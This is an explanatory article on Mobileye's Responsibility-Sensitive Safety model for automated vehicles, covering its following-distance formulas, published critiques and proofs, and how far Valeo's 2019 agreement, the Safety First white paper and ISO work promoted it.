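# Mobileye's partnerships with Valeo and others to promote Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

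## What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is and why it needed partners

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for the distances an automated vehicle must keep from other road users and what it must do when a distance becomes too short. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, published RSS in 2017. Mobileye and its owner, Intel, then tried to persuade suppliers, carmakers and governments to accept RSS as a common definition of safe driving. The French supplier Valeo gave the most explicit support, in a January 2019 agreement.

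Amnon Shashua, a professor at the Hebrew University, co-founded Mobileye in Jerusalem in 1999. Mobileye's core product is the EyeQ chip, which processes camera images for functions such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, where a human remains the driver. Intel bought the company for $15.3 billion in 2017, relisted it on the stock market in 2022 and was still its controlling shareholder in late October 2026. At that time, *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (Globes, 2026) reported that Shashua planned to step down as chief executive and that Mobileye had not yet named a successor.

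Three Mobileye researchers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a practical way to show that a self-driving car is safe. They estimated the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and assumed the public would want the rate for self-driving cars to be a thousand times lower. To demonstrate that rate through road testing, a developer would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

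RSS also could not promise that there would be no accidents. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, cannot avoid a collision if one of them steers into it. RSS therefore has a more modest aim, which is that the vehicle should never cause an accident and should be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm someone. RSS sets out in numbers, beforehand, what counts as reasonable, which a court would work out after the event.

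### The rule for following another car

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. The worst case that the rear car has to reckon with is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car, which has not reacted yet, is still speeding up. The rear car then brakes too, perhaps more gently, until both have stopped. The safe distance is the starting gap that just prevents a collision:

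$$d = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{accel}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{accel})^2}{2\,a_{minbrake}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{maxbrake}}$$

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. Term by term:

- $v_r\,\rho$ is the road that the rear car covers at its present speed before it reacts.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{accel}\,\rho^2$ is the extra road it covers if it spends the reaction time accelerating at the highest rate allowed, $a_{accel}$.
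- The third term is its stopping distance from the higher speed it has then reached. The rate $a_{minbrake}$ is a minimum because the car must brake at least this hard; it may brake harder.
- The last term is the front car's own stopping distance at $a_{maxbrake}$, the hardest braking that the rear car assumes. It comes off the total because the front car does not stop on the spot.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s), one behind the other, with $a_{accel}$ at 3.5 m/s², $a_{minbrake}$ at 5.8 m/s² and $a_{maxbrake}$ at 11 m/s². If the rear car takes 1 second to react, it travels 30.6 m in that time, plus 1.75 m from accelerating, and then needs 100 m to stop. The front car needs 42.4 m to stop, so the safe distance is about 90 m. With a reaction time of 0.03 seconds, the safe distance falls to about 40 m.

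About 30 m of that saving is distance the car no longer travels before reacting. Most of the rest is shorter braking distance, because the car no longer gains 12.6 km/h before it brakes. The two-second rule, which Mobileye offers as the human equivalent, would give 61 m at this speed, regardless of the brakes or reaction time. A reaction time of 0.03 seconds is very short even for a machine. Hasuo (2022) quotes a sample value of 0.3 seconds in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an independent introduction to the model. That value gives 53 m in this example.

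### The proper response and the other rules

When the gap drops below the safe distance, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must make a *proper response*. During the reaction time, it may accelerate by no more than $a_{accel}$. After that, it must brake by at least $a_{minbrake}$ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not start moving until the gap is safe.

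The proof that this works is short. A collision can only happen after the situation has become dangerous, and when it first becomes dangerous, the gap is by definition just large enough for the proper response to succeed. So the car either gets back to a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front, and the same argument applies the next time the situation becomes dangerous. Hasuo explains that the method is attractive because it turns a question about the future into a condition that a computer can check now, from current speeds and positions.

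Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted the check to require little computation. The car calculates its proper response to each neighbouring vehicle separately, which gives an upper limit on its acceleration for each, and stays within the lowest limit. They chose the definitions so that the limits never conflict. If they had also required a front car to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind, the rules could have told it to accelerate and brake at the same time.

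The rule on following distance is the first of five. The second, against reckless cutting in, has its own formula for sideways distance, which assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the reaction time and then correct. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the distance that became unsafe last decides whether the response is to brake or to stop moving sideways. The other three rules are that right of way is given, not taken; that a vehicle must be careful where visibility is limited; and that it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

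Other software plans the vehicle's route and manoeuvres. RSS forms a *safety envelope* around that software, a separate check that rejects any proposed action that would lead to danger.

### Why Mobileye could not do this alone

In November 2017, Shashua argued in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* that building RSS into Mobileye's own cars would not be enough, and that the model needed transparency and public acceptance. Two features of the model's mathematics suggest the same conclusion.

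The formula depends on the values put into it, and physics does not supply them all. The rear car has to assume how hard the car ahead can brake. If it assumes a very high figure, the car ahead will almost never brake harder than that, but the rear car will keep such a long gap that it holds up traffic. In the extreme case of unlimited braking, the last term of the formula disappears and the 90 m gap in the example becomes 132 m. If it assumes a low figure, the gap may be too short. A car that assumes 8 m/s² instead of 11 keeps a gap of 74 m, which is 16 m too short if the car in front brakes at 11 and the follower responds only at the required minimum.

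Whoever decides how much of this risk to accept decides for everybody on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to set the values, with different ones possible for wet or icy roads and for human drivers. Nobody had done so when Intel released its RSS software library. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the library's documentation, describes the values as "not yet defined and open for discussion/regulation", and the library lets users change them.

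The guarantee also depends on other road users' behaviour. A car that follows the rules will not run into the one ahead, provided the car ahead brakes no harder than assumed and does not roll backwards, but it can still be hit by others. The larger promise, which the authors call "utopia", is that there will be no collisions if *all* road users keep to the assumptions and respond properly. One manufacturer cannot bring that about alone.

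Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) wrote in *Vision Zero* that eliminating nearly all accidents would require regions to enforce RSS on all vehicles by regulation, including cars with human drivers, for which they proposed a driver-assistance version. They still expected some accidents, because brakes fail and sensors miss things. Their estimate that at least 99% of accidents would disappear assumes that such failures happen in fewer than one in 100 dangerous situations. They presented that figure as reasonable but did not measure it.

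Liability gave manufacturers a reason to consider RSS. If everybody accepts the rules, the party that broke them is to blame for a crash, and Hasuo notes that the current vagueness about where a manufacturer's responsibility ends may be holding back automated driving. But a company cannot set the limits of its own responsibility. Critics had already suggested that RSS was a way to make manufacturers immune. Shashua called this a misunderstanding, because under RSS a vehicle with a green light would still be at fault if it drove into a car blocking the junction.

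Mobileye also had a commercial interest. It competes with other suppliers to sell driving systems to carmakers, and the second half of the 2017 paper describes a system design that meets the standard proposed in the first half. Shashua also dismissed safety claims based on having more sensors or test miles than competitors. He had good arguments for this, but a rule that made such claims irrelevant would also have suited a firm that built its business on inexpensive cameras. Rivals would have to decide whether they wanted a competitor to write the test their own cars must pass.

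Intel's undated fact sheet, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, presents the model as an "open, technology-neutral framework" and a starting point for the industry, compatible with any automated driving system and adjustable to each country's norms. This is a fair description of the formulas. The following-distance rule does not refer to a camera, a chip or a map, and anyone can compute it. But whoever wrote the first draft still has an advantage, and another supplier's signature was always going to carry more weight than the owner's assurance that the model was neutral.

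### Ice, worn brakes and imperfect sensors

The main technical objection came from a project that Intel funded. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what happens to the proof when the vehicle does not know the true values of the quantities in the formula. Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk worked at Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh firm. Jack Weast worked at Intel and was one of the model's main advocates, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss as a competitor's.

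Sensors make errors, and there is always a small chance that a run of bad readings will cause a crash. Brakes overheat, get wet and wear out. A slope changes the stopping distance, and a bend uses up grip that the tyres would otherwise have for braking. Average road conditions are little help, because an emergency stop depends on the surface under each tyre during those few seconds. For example, the front car may brake on a cleared track in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

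Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe following distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a reaction time of half a second. If both cars have good brakes and grip, the distance is about 40 m. If the rear car is on ice and the front car is on a good surface, it can reach 727 m. A vehicle that always allowed for ice would be impractical on a dry road, but if it always assumed good grip, it would have no safety guarantee in winter.

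Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula and added an equation to cover it. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so a rear car with much better brakes can satisfy it even if the cars would have collided before stopping. The 2017 proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder than the rear one.

To address the larger problem, they proposed dividing the conditions in which a vehicle may drive into many small regions, such as dry flat road or icy hill, each with its own limits on braking and grip. Engineers can then prove safety within each region. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has correctly recognised which region it is in. For this they proposed using probabilities, so that freezing temperatures after rain would make the car assume ice before it had detected any.

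A year later, Weast (2020) argued in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that a sensing error matters only if it stops the vehicle from complying with RSS. Missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road, for example, doesn't matter because the vehicle doesn't need to respond to it. To guard against the errors that do matter, he proposed two independent sensing systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), each able to support safe driving by itself. He calculated that if each system fails in a relevant way once in 10,000 hours, both will fail together once in 100 million hours.

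The first point is sound and reduces the problem. The multiplication is more doubtful because it is valid only if the two systems fail for unrelated reasons, and heavy snow can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time. It also supports the case for the product Mobileye was developing, which pairs a camera system with a separate radar and lidar system.

A second set of sensors also does not reveal how worn the brakes of the car ahead are. Weast relied instead on "reasonable and foreseeable" assumptions about other drivers, so that an automated car would not have to keep its distance as though every vehicle in front had the brakes of a racing car. This is sensible, but it leaves open who decides what is reasonable and therefore how the parameters are set.

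Engineers are still working on the problem. *VLM-CASE* (2026), which proposes safety envelopes that adapt to their surroundings, repeats the complaint that parameters fixed at the design stage are either unsafe or too cautious on real roads. It also cites real-traffic studies in which parameters matched to average human driving were not necessarily cautious enough for bad conditions or efficient enough for good ones. Koopman and colleagues had not expected engineering alone to settle the balance between safety and usefulness, and recommended that RSS's backers take that question to governments and standards organisations.

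## The Valeo agreement of January 2019 and what can be traced to it

Valeo and Mobileye signed their agreement on 8 January 2019 at CES, the technology trade fair in Las Vegas. Valeo (2019) gave its purpose as developing and promoting a new safety standard for automated vehicles based on RSS, "with the goal of a widespread industry adoption". The companies would work towards this in Europe, the United States and China. They agreed on four kinds of work:

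- drafting frameworks for verifying that automated vehicles are safe and for deploying them commercially
- funding public research on RSS
- contributing to draft standards
- taking part in the committees and working groups of standards organisations

Jacques Aschenbroich, then Valeo's chairman and chief executive, said Valeo would "support and collaborate on RSS". The company also offered its knowledge of sensors. It made cameras, radars, ultrasonic sensors and a lidar already in mass production, so its support helped Mobileye argue that RSS applied to more than camera-based cars.

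Neither company gave a sum or a deadline, or named a document they would produce. They also didn't say which of them would do what, so the research money could have come from one or both. Valeo did not commit to using RSS in its own products. Intel (2019) announced the agreement the same day under the heading "How Valeo is Adopting RSS", but listed only the same four kinds of work. Intel's wording was weaker in one respect, since it wrote of promoting "AV safety standards" where Valeo had written of "an RSS-based technology standard".

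The agreement's terms were so loose that Valeo could have met most of them by sending an engineer to meetings it would have attended anyway. This makes it hard to tell what the agreement changed.

### The business between the two companies

Valeo was already a commercial partner of Mobileye. On 11 March 2015, the two companies had signed a cooperation agreement under which Valeo would design and manufacture front-facing cameras around Mobileye's EyeQ chips and image-processing software. All of Valeo's front-facing cameras would use EyeQ for the term of the agreement, whose length Valeo (2015) did not give. The companies also planned a joint automated-driving product combining Mobileye's cameras with Valeo's laser scanners.

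Valeo therefore had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Mobileye when it endorsed RSS. Its endorsement still had some value, since Valeo knew the technology well and sold many sensors that Mobileye did not make. But it is weaker evidence of the model's neutrality than an endorsement from a supplier with no such tie.

According to Mobileye's *Valeo has produced its 20 millionth front camera system* (2023), Valeo made its 10 millionth camera with Mobileye technology in November 2022 and its 20 millionth on 15 November 2023. Three factories in Europe and China were making up to 40,000 cameras a day for 12 carmakers. The companies also announced a collaboration on imaging radar in September 2023.

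In March 2025, Volkswagen chose Mobileye and Valeo to supply a new driver-assistance system for future cars on its MQB platform, which several of its brands share. Mobileye supplies its Surround ADAS package, which includes the EyeQ6 High processor and mapping, while Valeo supplies the control units, sensors and parking functions. The system allows hands-free driving on approved roads. Mobileye (2026) estimated in January 2026 that it would deliver more than 19 million Surround ADAS systems in the coming years. A US carmaker accounts for 9 million of them, and the Volkswagen programmes are part of the rest.

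This business would probably look much the same without the 2019 agreement. Valeo and Mobileye had established it before RSS existed, and it consists mainly of driver assistance. In 2023, Mobileye recounted the partnership's history starting with the choice of EyeQ in 2015, and did not mention the RSS agreement.

### Frameworks, standards and committees

Valeo and Mobileye do not appear to have published a joint framework for verifying or deploying automated vehicles. Valeo did contribute to French work of this kind. Florent Meurville, a senior product-safety expert at the company, was closely involved in SAM, a French project that helped define the national rules for automated driving, according to his Automotive IQ speaker biography, *Florent Meurville*. No public source connects that work with RSS or Mobileye.

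Valeo has a clearer record on standards committees. According to Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo's *Florent Meurville*, a biography for a 2026 conference, Meurville represents France in the groups working on ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving systems; ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles; and the third edition of ISO 26262, on failures in vehicle electronics. Committees like these fit the description in the agreement. But Meurville sits on them for France, and a supplier of Valeo's size would want a seat even without an agreement with Mobileye. Neither biography mentions RSS.

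There is less evidence of Valeo's involvement at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards. Intel's Weast chaired the IEEE group that began work on a standard for safety models in automated driving. This was the most obvious place for Valeo to help, but the list of the group's eight voting companies in May 2026 does not include Valeo, Mobileye or Intel (IEEE, 2026). The list dates from four years after the group published its standard, so Valeo may have taken part earlier.

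Mobileye's own accounts add little. In an overview written while the IEEE group was still drafting, Mobileye wrote that Valeo "will collaborate" on policies and technologies. It mentioned the frameworks and the research funding but not the work on draft standards and committees. The short entry on Valeo in Mobileye's *RSS fact sheet* says that Valeo "is contributing to research of RSS" but does not identify the research.

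### The French proof of RSS

The best candidate for that research is 3SA, a four-year project on using simulation to demonstrate that automated vehicles are safe. SystemX, a technology institute near Paris founded in 2012 under a French state investment programme, announced the project in July 2019 (SystemX, 2019). Its ten industrial partners included Valeo, Renault and PSA, the owner of Peugeot. The project had the equivalent of 15 full-time posts and focused on sensor models, a library of test scenarios and ways of analysing simulation results.

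RSS was not part of the announcement, but SystemX's closing presentation, *Clôture du projet 3SA* (2023), lists a formal model and safety proof of RSS among the project's results. A formal proof is written so that a computer program can check every step. The model and proof were a small part of the project, which ran from April 2019 to March 2023 according to the presentation, had 75 deliverables, and also took part in ISO and UN work on automated vehicles. SystemX credited that work to the project as a whole and did not say whether Valeo's staff took part.

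Paolo Crisafulli of SystemX wrote the proof with Safouan Taha and Burkhart Wolff, two computer scientists at laboratories in the Paris-Saclay area. They published the first version in 2021 as a technical report, *Modelling and Proving Safety in Autonomous Cars Scenarios in HOL-CSP*, and extended it in a later paper, which SystemX lists among 3SA's publications.

*Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, the later paper, by Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, models each car as a mathematical process running alongside the others. Time advances in steps of any length shorter than the reaction time. At each step, every car picks an acceleration from the range that RSS allows and keeps it until the next step. The proof must work for every possible choice by every car, so it covers infinitely many journeys, whereas a simulation can try only some of them.

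The proof assumes that every car knows the exact position, speed and acceleration of all the others and never mistakes one kind of road user for another. It also assumes that slopes, wind and loss of grip never change a car's chosen acceleration, and that all cars stay in their lanes, obey RSS and have the same limits on braking and acceleration. The proof therefore checks the logic of RSS but does not address the objections of Koopman and colleagues about ice and worn brakes.

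#### What was wrong with the original argument

Crisafulli and colleagues found gaps in the 2017 proof. According to their reconstruction, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered the cars' positions at the start and end of the reaction time, and assumed that if the front car was ahead at both moments, no collision had happened in between.

Even if the rear car is behind the front car at the end of the interval, the two may have collided during it. The equations treat the cars as points that can pass through each other, so a fast rear car could hit the front car partway through and be behind it again by the end. This can happen when the rear car brakes while the front car accelerates, or when both brake. The 2017 proof also did not properly handle the moment when a car stops and its motion changes abruptly.

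The repair begins by separating the car's reaction time from the interval between one check of the positions and the next, which the original argument had merged. The interval between checks is part of the proof and can be as short as necessary.

Crisafulli and colleagues then looked for a condition that stays true from step to step. Let $b_r = v_r^2/(2\,a_{minbrake})$ be the rear car's stopping distance at the minimum required braking, and $b_f = v_f^2/(2\,a_{maxbrake})$ the front car's stopping distance at the hardest braking. The condition is that the gap always exceeds the difference between them, or zero if the difference is negative:

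$$gap > \max(0,\; b_r - b_f)$$

For two cars at 110 km/h, with the braking values used earlier, the difference is 38 m. The RSS safe distance is longer because it also allows for reaction time.

Suppose the condition holds at the start of a step, and mark the values at the end of the step with a dash. The front car cannot brake harder than $a_{maxbrake}$, so it travels at least $b_f - b_f'$, the amount by which its stopping distance has shrunk. If the gap is below the RSS safe distance, the rear car is already braking at $a_{minbrake}$ or harder, so it travels at most $b_r - b_r'$. Subtracting one from the other gives

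$$gap' - (b_r' - b_f') \;\geq\; gap - (b_r - b_f) \;>\; 0$$

and the gap is still larger than the difference in stopping distances. If the gap is at or above the RSS safe distance, the rear car may accelerate, but the RSS formula has already reserved room for a full reaction time of acceleration, and the step is shorter than that.

In the remaining cases, the front car needs more road to stop than the rear car does, so $b_r - b_f$ is negative and the inequality alone does not rule out a collision. Crisafulli and colleagues dealt with these cases separately.

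The theorem was right even though the published argument for it was wrong. Crisafulli and colleagues say this is common when mathematicians put published proofs through a proof checker, and they call the original work a milestone. The proofs in the 2021 report took about three person-months to write. A laptop can recheck them and produce the report in 55 seconds, which is useful if the rules change.

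#### More cars and sideways movement

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had claimed that the result extends easily from two cars to a line of cars. Crisafulli and colleagues agreed, and proved the extension in only about 100 extra lines.

The proof for sideways movement was much harder. In the following-distance rule, speeds are never negative, because a car that gets too close stops. A car can drift sideways in either direction, and the proof had to distinguish 64 cases. The proof also gives a rule for keeping to a lane, if its edges are treated as two more vehicles. The later paper left bends and junctions for future work.

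Crisafulli and colleagues also questioned RSS itself. In the 2021 report, they noted that it requires a gap of nearly 60 m at 133 km/h, even with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. They doubted that, with distances that large, the model could handle curved streets and obstacles as its inventors claimed. They thought pavements, for example, needed their own rule.

#### Test cases from the proof

Crisafulli and colleagues also used the proof to design tests for real vehicles, since a proof about a model does not show that a particular car behaves like the model. They turned the points at which the proof needs a different argument into test cases, because the car's software might go wrong at each of them. This testing is the part of their work closest to the "frameworks for the verification" of safe vehicles in the Valeo agreement.

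Most combinations of speeds and gap need no test. If the gap is at least the RSS safe distance, the car may do anything it physically can. If the gap is no more than the difference in stopping distances, a collision may be unavoidable, but this never happens when all cars follow RSS. Between these two limits, the car must brake at $a_{minbrake}$ or harder, and a tester can check whether it does. The later paper divides this region into four classes, according to which car has the longer stopping distance and whether either car stops during the reaction time. The classes come from the proof, so a tester knows that none is missing.

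The tester measures the car's movements with instruments on the track, without examining its internal workings, so the assumption of perfect sensors matters less. But the region to be tested can be very thin, only about 1.5 m deep at 110 km/h and a reaction time of 0.03 seconds. Crisafulli and colleagues therefore also proposed tests outside it, such as one in which the gap suddenly shrinks because the car in front has crashed. They derived the classes by hand, and SystemX later advertised an internship to generate runnable simulations from the proof.

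### RSS+, a shorter following distance

While working on the proof, Crisafulli and colleagues found that the RSS formula is more cautious than necessary. It assumes that the car accelerates at the maximum permitted rate, $a_{accel}$, during the reaction time, but the car's actual acceleration is known and usually much lower. Their variant, RSS+, replaces $a_{accel}$ with the current acceleration, and they proved that the shorter distance is still safe.

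A car holding a steady 110 km/h with a reaction time of 1 second travels 30.6 m before braking and another 80.5 m while stopping. Subtracting the front car's stopping distance of 42.4 m gives 69 m instead of 90 m. The table gives the distances Crisafulli and colleagues calculated for two cars travelling at the same speed, with the rear car neither accelerating nor braking.

| Speed | RSS, 1 s | RSS+, 1 s | RSS, 0.03 s | RSS+, 0.03 s |
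|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 33 m | 22 m | 9 m | 8 m |
| 80 km/h | 58 m | 42 m | 21 m | 21 m |
| 110 km/h | 90 m | 69 m | 40 m | 39 m |
| 130 km/h | 114 m | 89 m | 55 m | 54 m |

The saving almost disappears at 0.03 seconds, the value that Crisafulli and colleagues use for an automated car. A car can gain only about 0.4 km/h in that time, so assuming the worst adds little to the distance. With the 0.3 seconds that Hasuo quotes, RSS+ would give 47 m at 110 km/h instead of 53 m, a modest improvement.

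Automated cars would benefit more from the smoother ride. Under the original rule, a car close to the safe distance can switch between accelerating and braking hard. RSS+ lets it choose a gentler acceleration that keeps the gap safe, and often avoid hard braking.

Crisafulli and colleagues suggested using the shorter distances to warn human drivers, whose reaction time is closer to 1 second. This would suit Valeo, which sells driver assistance. But RSS+ is safe only if, during the reaction time, the car accelerates no harder than the formula assumes. Software can guarantee that in an automated car, but a human driver may press the accelerator hard just before the warning sounds.

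### Did the agreement lead to this research?

The proof began outside 3SA. Crisafulli and colleagues delivered the 2021 report to SVR, a sister project on the safety of driverless shuttles and robotaxis, and 3SA then took the work further. SystemX's internship offer, *Génération de simulations automobile à partir d’un modèle formel*, places the new work in 3SA and refers to the RSS proof as earlier work. The sideways proof appears only in the later paper, so it is probably the main addition from the 3SA period.

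Valeo belonged to both projects. When SystemX announced SVR in April 2019, it listed Valeo among the project's nine industrial partners, along with Renault, PSA, the Paris transport operator RATP and the railway company SNCF (SystemX, 2019). The 2021 report reserves the rights to SystemX and SVR's partners, so Valeo has a formal connection with the proof.

Valeo may also have helped pay for the study. The 2021 report acknowledges French public funds. In the later paper, Crisafulli and colleagues add that industrial partners, whom they do not name, funded the study because they were dissatisfied with the limits of simulation. If Valeo was one of them, it funded public research on RSS, as its agreement with Mobileye had envisaged.

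But there are good reasons not to credit the agreement. SVR started in January 2019, the month Valeo signed, so SystemX must have planned it earlier. Both projects built on a programme that SystemX had started in 2015, two years before Mobileye published RSS. The researchers also had their own reasons to choose RSS, which was well known and came with a proof they could check. None of the projects' announcements, presentations or papers mentions the agreement.

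The public record supports the narrower conclusion that Valeo belonged to two consortia that produced public research on RSS in the years after it signed the agreement. The same is true of Renault, which was not a party to it.

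## Carmakers, suppliers and the route through ISO

In July 2019, six months after the Valeo agreement, eleven companies published the white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019). The companies were Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, FCA US, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen. Weast was one of Intel's two authors. Valeo did not take part, although its agreement with Mobileye was about this kind of work.

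The white paper summarises known methods for designing and testing cars that do all the driving under at least some conditions. Its goal is a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated cars should do less harm than the average human driver. The companies hoped to contribute to industry-wide standards but set no requirements, and each reserved the right to work differently. Their joint press release, which Intel published the same day, also called the framework "non-binding".

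### Where RSS appears in the white paper

Wood and colleagues start from twelve principles, taken mainly from public authorities and consumer bodies. They use these and existing safety standards to derive thirteen capabilities that an automated car needs, such as knowing its location. They then describe twenty elements, such as sensors and brakes, that provide the capabilities. RSS appears under the ninth element, Drive Planning, which takes up little more than a page of an almost 150-page document.

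There, Wood and colleagues call formal rules a "promising solution" for avoiding collisions without holding up traffic. Their first example is the 2017 RSS paper, which they cite by its authors' names and describe only as "a theoretical approach". Their second is Rulebooks, a method that ranks driving rules by importance so that when rules conflict, the car breaks the least important one. Rulebooks came from nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv, so two of the eleven companies had their own models in the text. Wood and colleagues add that somebody still has to apply such rules to real mixed traffic and evaluate the effect.

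The name RSS does not appear in the Drive Planning section or the list of abbreviations, but the content is easy to recognise. The table compares the five rules on Mobileye's RSS page with those in the white paper.

| RSS | White paper |
|---|---|
| Don't hit the car in front; don't cut in recklessly | Keep a safe distance lengthwise and sideways |
| Right of way is given, not taken | The same, in the same words |
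| Be cautious where visibility is limited | Be cautious where other road users may be hidden |
| If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must | Evade danger legally if possible; otherwise it "may be possible" to put some traffic rules above others |
| No separate rule | Obey all traffic rules that apply |

The white paper also borrows the terms "dangerous situation" and "proper response", and the argument that a car that responds properly as soon as danger begins should not cause a collision. But it leaves out the formulas and the minimum braking rate. In the white paper, a proper response is any reaction that returns the car to a safe state, so a company could follow it while using a quite different model.

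Wood and colleagues do support one of Mobileye's main requests, writing that agreeing on rules and parameters in advance could reduce uncertainty. California law, for example, forbids driving faster than is safe for current conditions but doesn't define "safe". They suggest that an authority could supply values for a formal safety model, which a car could then use to compute what the law requires.

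### Intel's description of the white paper

On the day of publication, Intel announced that the paper "builds on" RSS. Later in the same announcement, Intel correctly places RSS under the Drive Planning element, which is a more exact description. "Builds on" would be fair for the one page on Drive Planning but is misleading for the whole paper, which would need few changes if that page were removed.

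The two approaches differ on what counts as safe. RSS is meant to ensure that a car's decisions never cause an accident. Wood and colleagues accept that an automated car may do slightly worse than a human in some rare situations, provided it does better overall. They rely on testing to show this, whereas Mobileye had offered RSS as a way to avoid proving safety by counting miles. For a motorway system, they expect several million kilometres of real driving, combined with simulation and selected scenarios, and recommend testing the planning software mainly in simulation.

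Intel also wrote that the paper reconciles the industry's approaches into a whole "where only the best and safest approach is taken". Wood and colleagues explicitly exclude choosing a technical solution from the paper's scope.

### From white paper to ISO specification

ISO, the international standards organisation, turned the white paper into a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, and published it in December 2020. Mobileye said this was widely seen as a first step towards a standard, and pointed out that the paper "includes RSS". Technical reports are only informative, however, so this one could not oblige a company to use RSS.

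In late April 2025, ISO replaced the report with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*. The specification adds requirements, which the report did not have, and covers in more detail both artificial intelligence and what a car's makers may assume of people and organisations outside the driving system. It applies to trucks and buses as well as cars, but exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published.

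RSS has no section of its own in the specification, and the foreword and introduction do not mention it. If it remains as an example, it is most likely in the annexes, which contain most of the "example solutions". These annexes are informative, so a company can meet the specification without following them. The specification also has no normative references (outside documents that a user must apply to comply), so it cannot make RSS compulsory by citing the 2017 paper or the IEEE standard.

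The specification is still in force, but ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, less than eight months after publishing it. A revision could in principle add a rule for following distances. That would be a change of direction, because since 2019 the text has developed into requirements for how companies should argue and check that their systems are safe, while companies choose their own driving rules.

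RSS did better at China ITS, a Chinese industry alliance. In January 2019, Intel reported that the alliance had approved a proposal to base a standard on RSS, with Intel chairing the working group. Mobileye lists the result as standard 0116-2019, which uses RSS to define minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and proper responses. The alliance's standards do not have the force of Chinese national standards, though Intel and Mobileye both call it the standards body for the world's largest car market.

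### The software library

Intel released an open-source C++ library so that others could build RSS into their own systems without waiting for a standard or writing the code themselves.

The car's software must describe the scene to the library, giving the speed and position of the car and of each object near it, how their lanes relate, who has priority where lanes cross, and the RSS parameters for each road user. For each object, the library computes the safe distances lengthwise and sideways, compares them with the actual distances and works out the proper response. It then combines the responses and returns the limits within which the car may accelerate, brake and move sideways, along with a list of the objects that pose a danger.

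In the earlier example of two cars at 110 km/h, a reaction time of 1 second gives a safe distance of 90 m. If the actual gap is 80 m, the library reports a dangerous situation and requires the rear car to brake at 5.8 m/s² or more. It does not operate the brakes itself. It also does not detect other vehicles, so it cannot protect a car from one that the sensors have missed.

The library made RSS easier to test, whatever sensors a company used. But because users choose the parameters, two companies could run it and keep very different distances from other vehicles.

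Baidu provided the best evidence that RSS could work outside Mobileye's products. It demonstrated RSS at a trade fair in January 2019 as part of Apollo, its open-source driving software. Intel called this the first open-source implementation and concluded that RSS was useful "with or without Mobileye technology or support". The demonstration showed that the formulas run in another company's software, but not how the cars behave in traffic.

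### Gentle braking for human drivers

Mobileye also wanted carmakers to use RSS in ordinary cars. In April 2019, Dagan, then Mobileye's head of products and strategy, presented a driver-assistance system that would make small corrections before a situation became an emergency (Dagan, 2019). Dagan compared careful driving to a social contract that fills gaps in traffic law, such as when two drivers want the same space. RSS would express that contract in numbers, and regulators might eventually make it binding.

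The technical proposal comes from *Vision Zero*, the paper in which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues adapted RSS for human drivers. They begin with a weakness of automatic emergency braking, which usually acts when the time to collision (the gap divided by the difference in speed) falls below about two seconds. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, 3 cm behind another travelling at 9.99 m/s. The time to collision is three seconds, so the system does nothing, although the rear driver could not react in time if the front car braked.

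Their alternative, automatic preventive braking, acts as soon as the gap becomes unsafe by the RSS definition. Braking hard at that point would alarm the driver and might cause a crash from behind, so the system increases its braking gradually. The rate of increase, $j$, is known as jerk. For a car that starts at constant speed and is fast enough to reach its full braking rate, the safe distance is:

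$$d = v_r T - \tfrac{1}{6}\,jT^3 + \frac{(v_r - \tfrac{1}{2}\,jT^2)^2}{2\,a_{minbrake}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{maxbrake}}, \qquad T = \frac{a_{minbrake}}{j}$$

$T$ is the time the braking takes to build up. The first two terms give the distance covered during that time, the third gives the remaining stopping distance, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance, as before. The safety argument is also unchanged.

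Braking more smoothly requires a longer gap. With a jerk of 5 m/s³ and the braking values used earlier, two cars at 110 km/h need 55 m between them, compared with 40 m for an automated car that reacts in 0.03 seconds and brakes at the full rate. A driver who keeps to the two-second rule, which gives a gap of 61 m, would never notice the system. If the driver followed only one second behind, at 31 m, the system would slow the car until the gap was safe or the system was off.

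Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected most drivers to accept preventive braking as they accept electronic stability control, which intervenes without most people noticing. The comparison is optimistic because stability control acts only when a car starts to skid, which is rare, whereas preventive braking would act whenever someone followed too closely. On a busy motorway, another car might then move into the gap.

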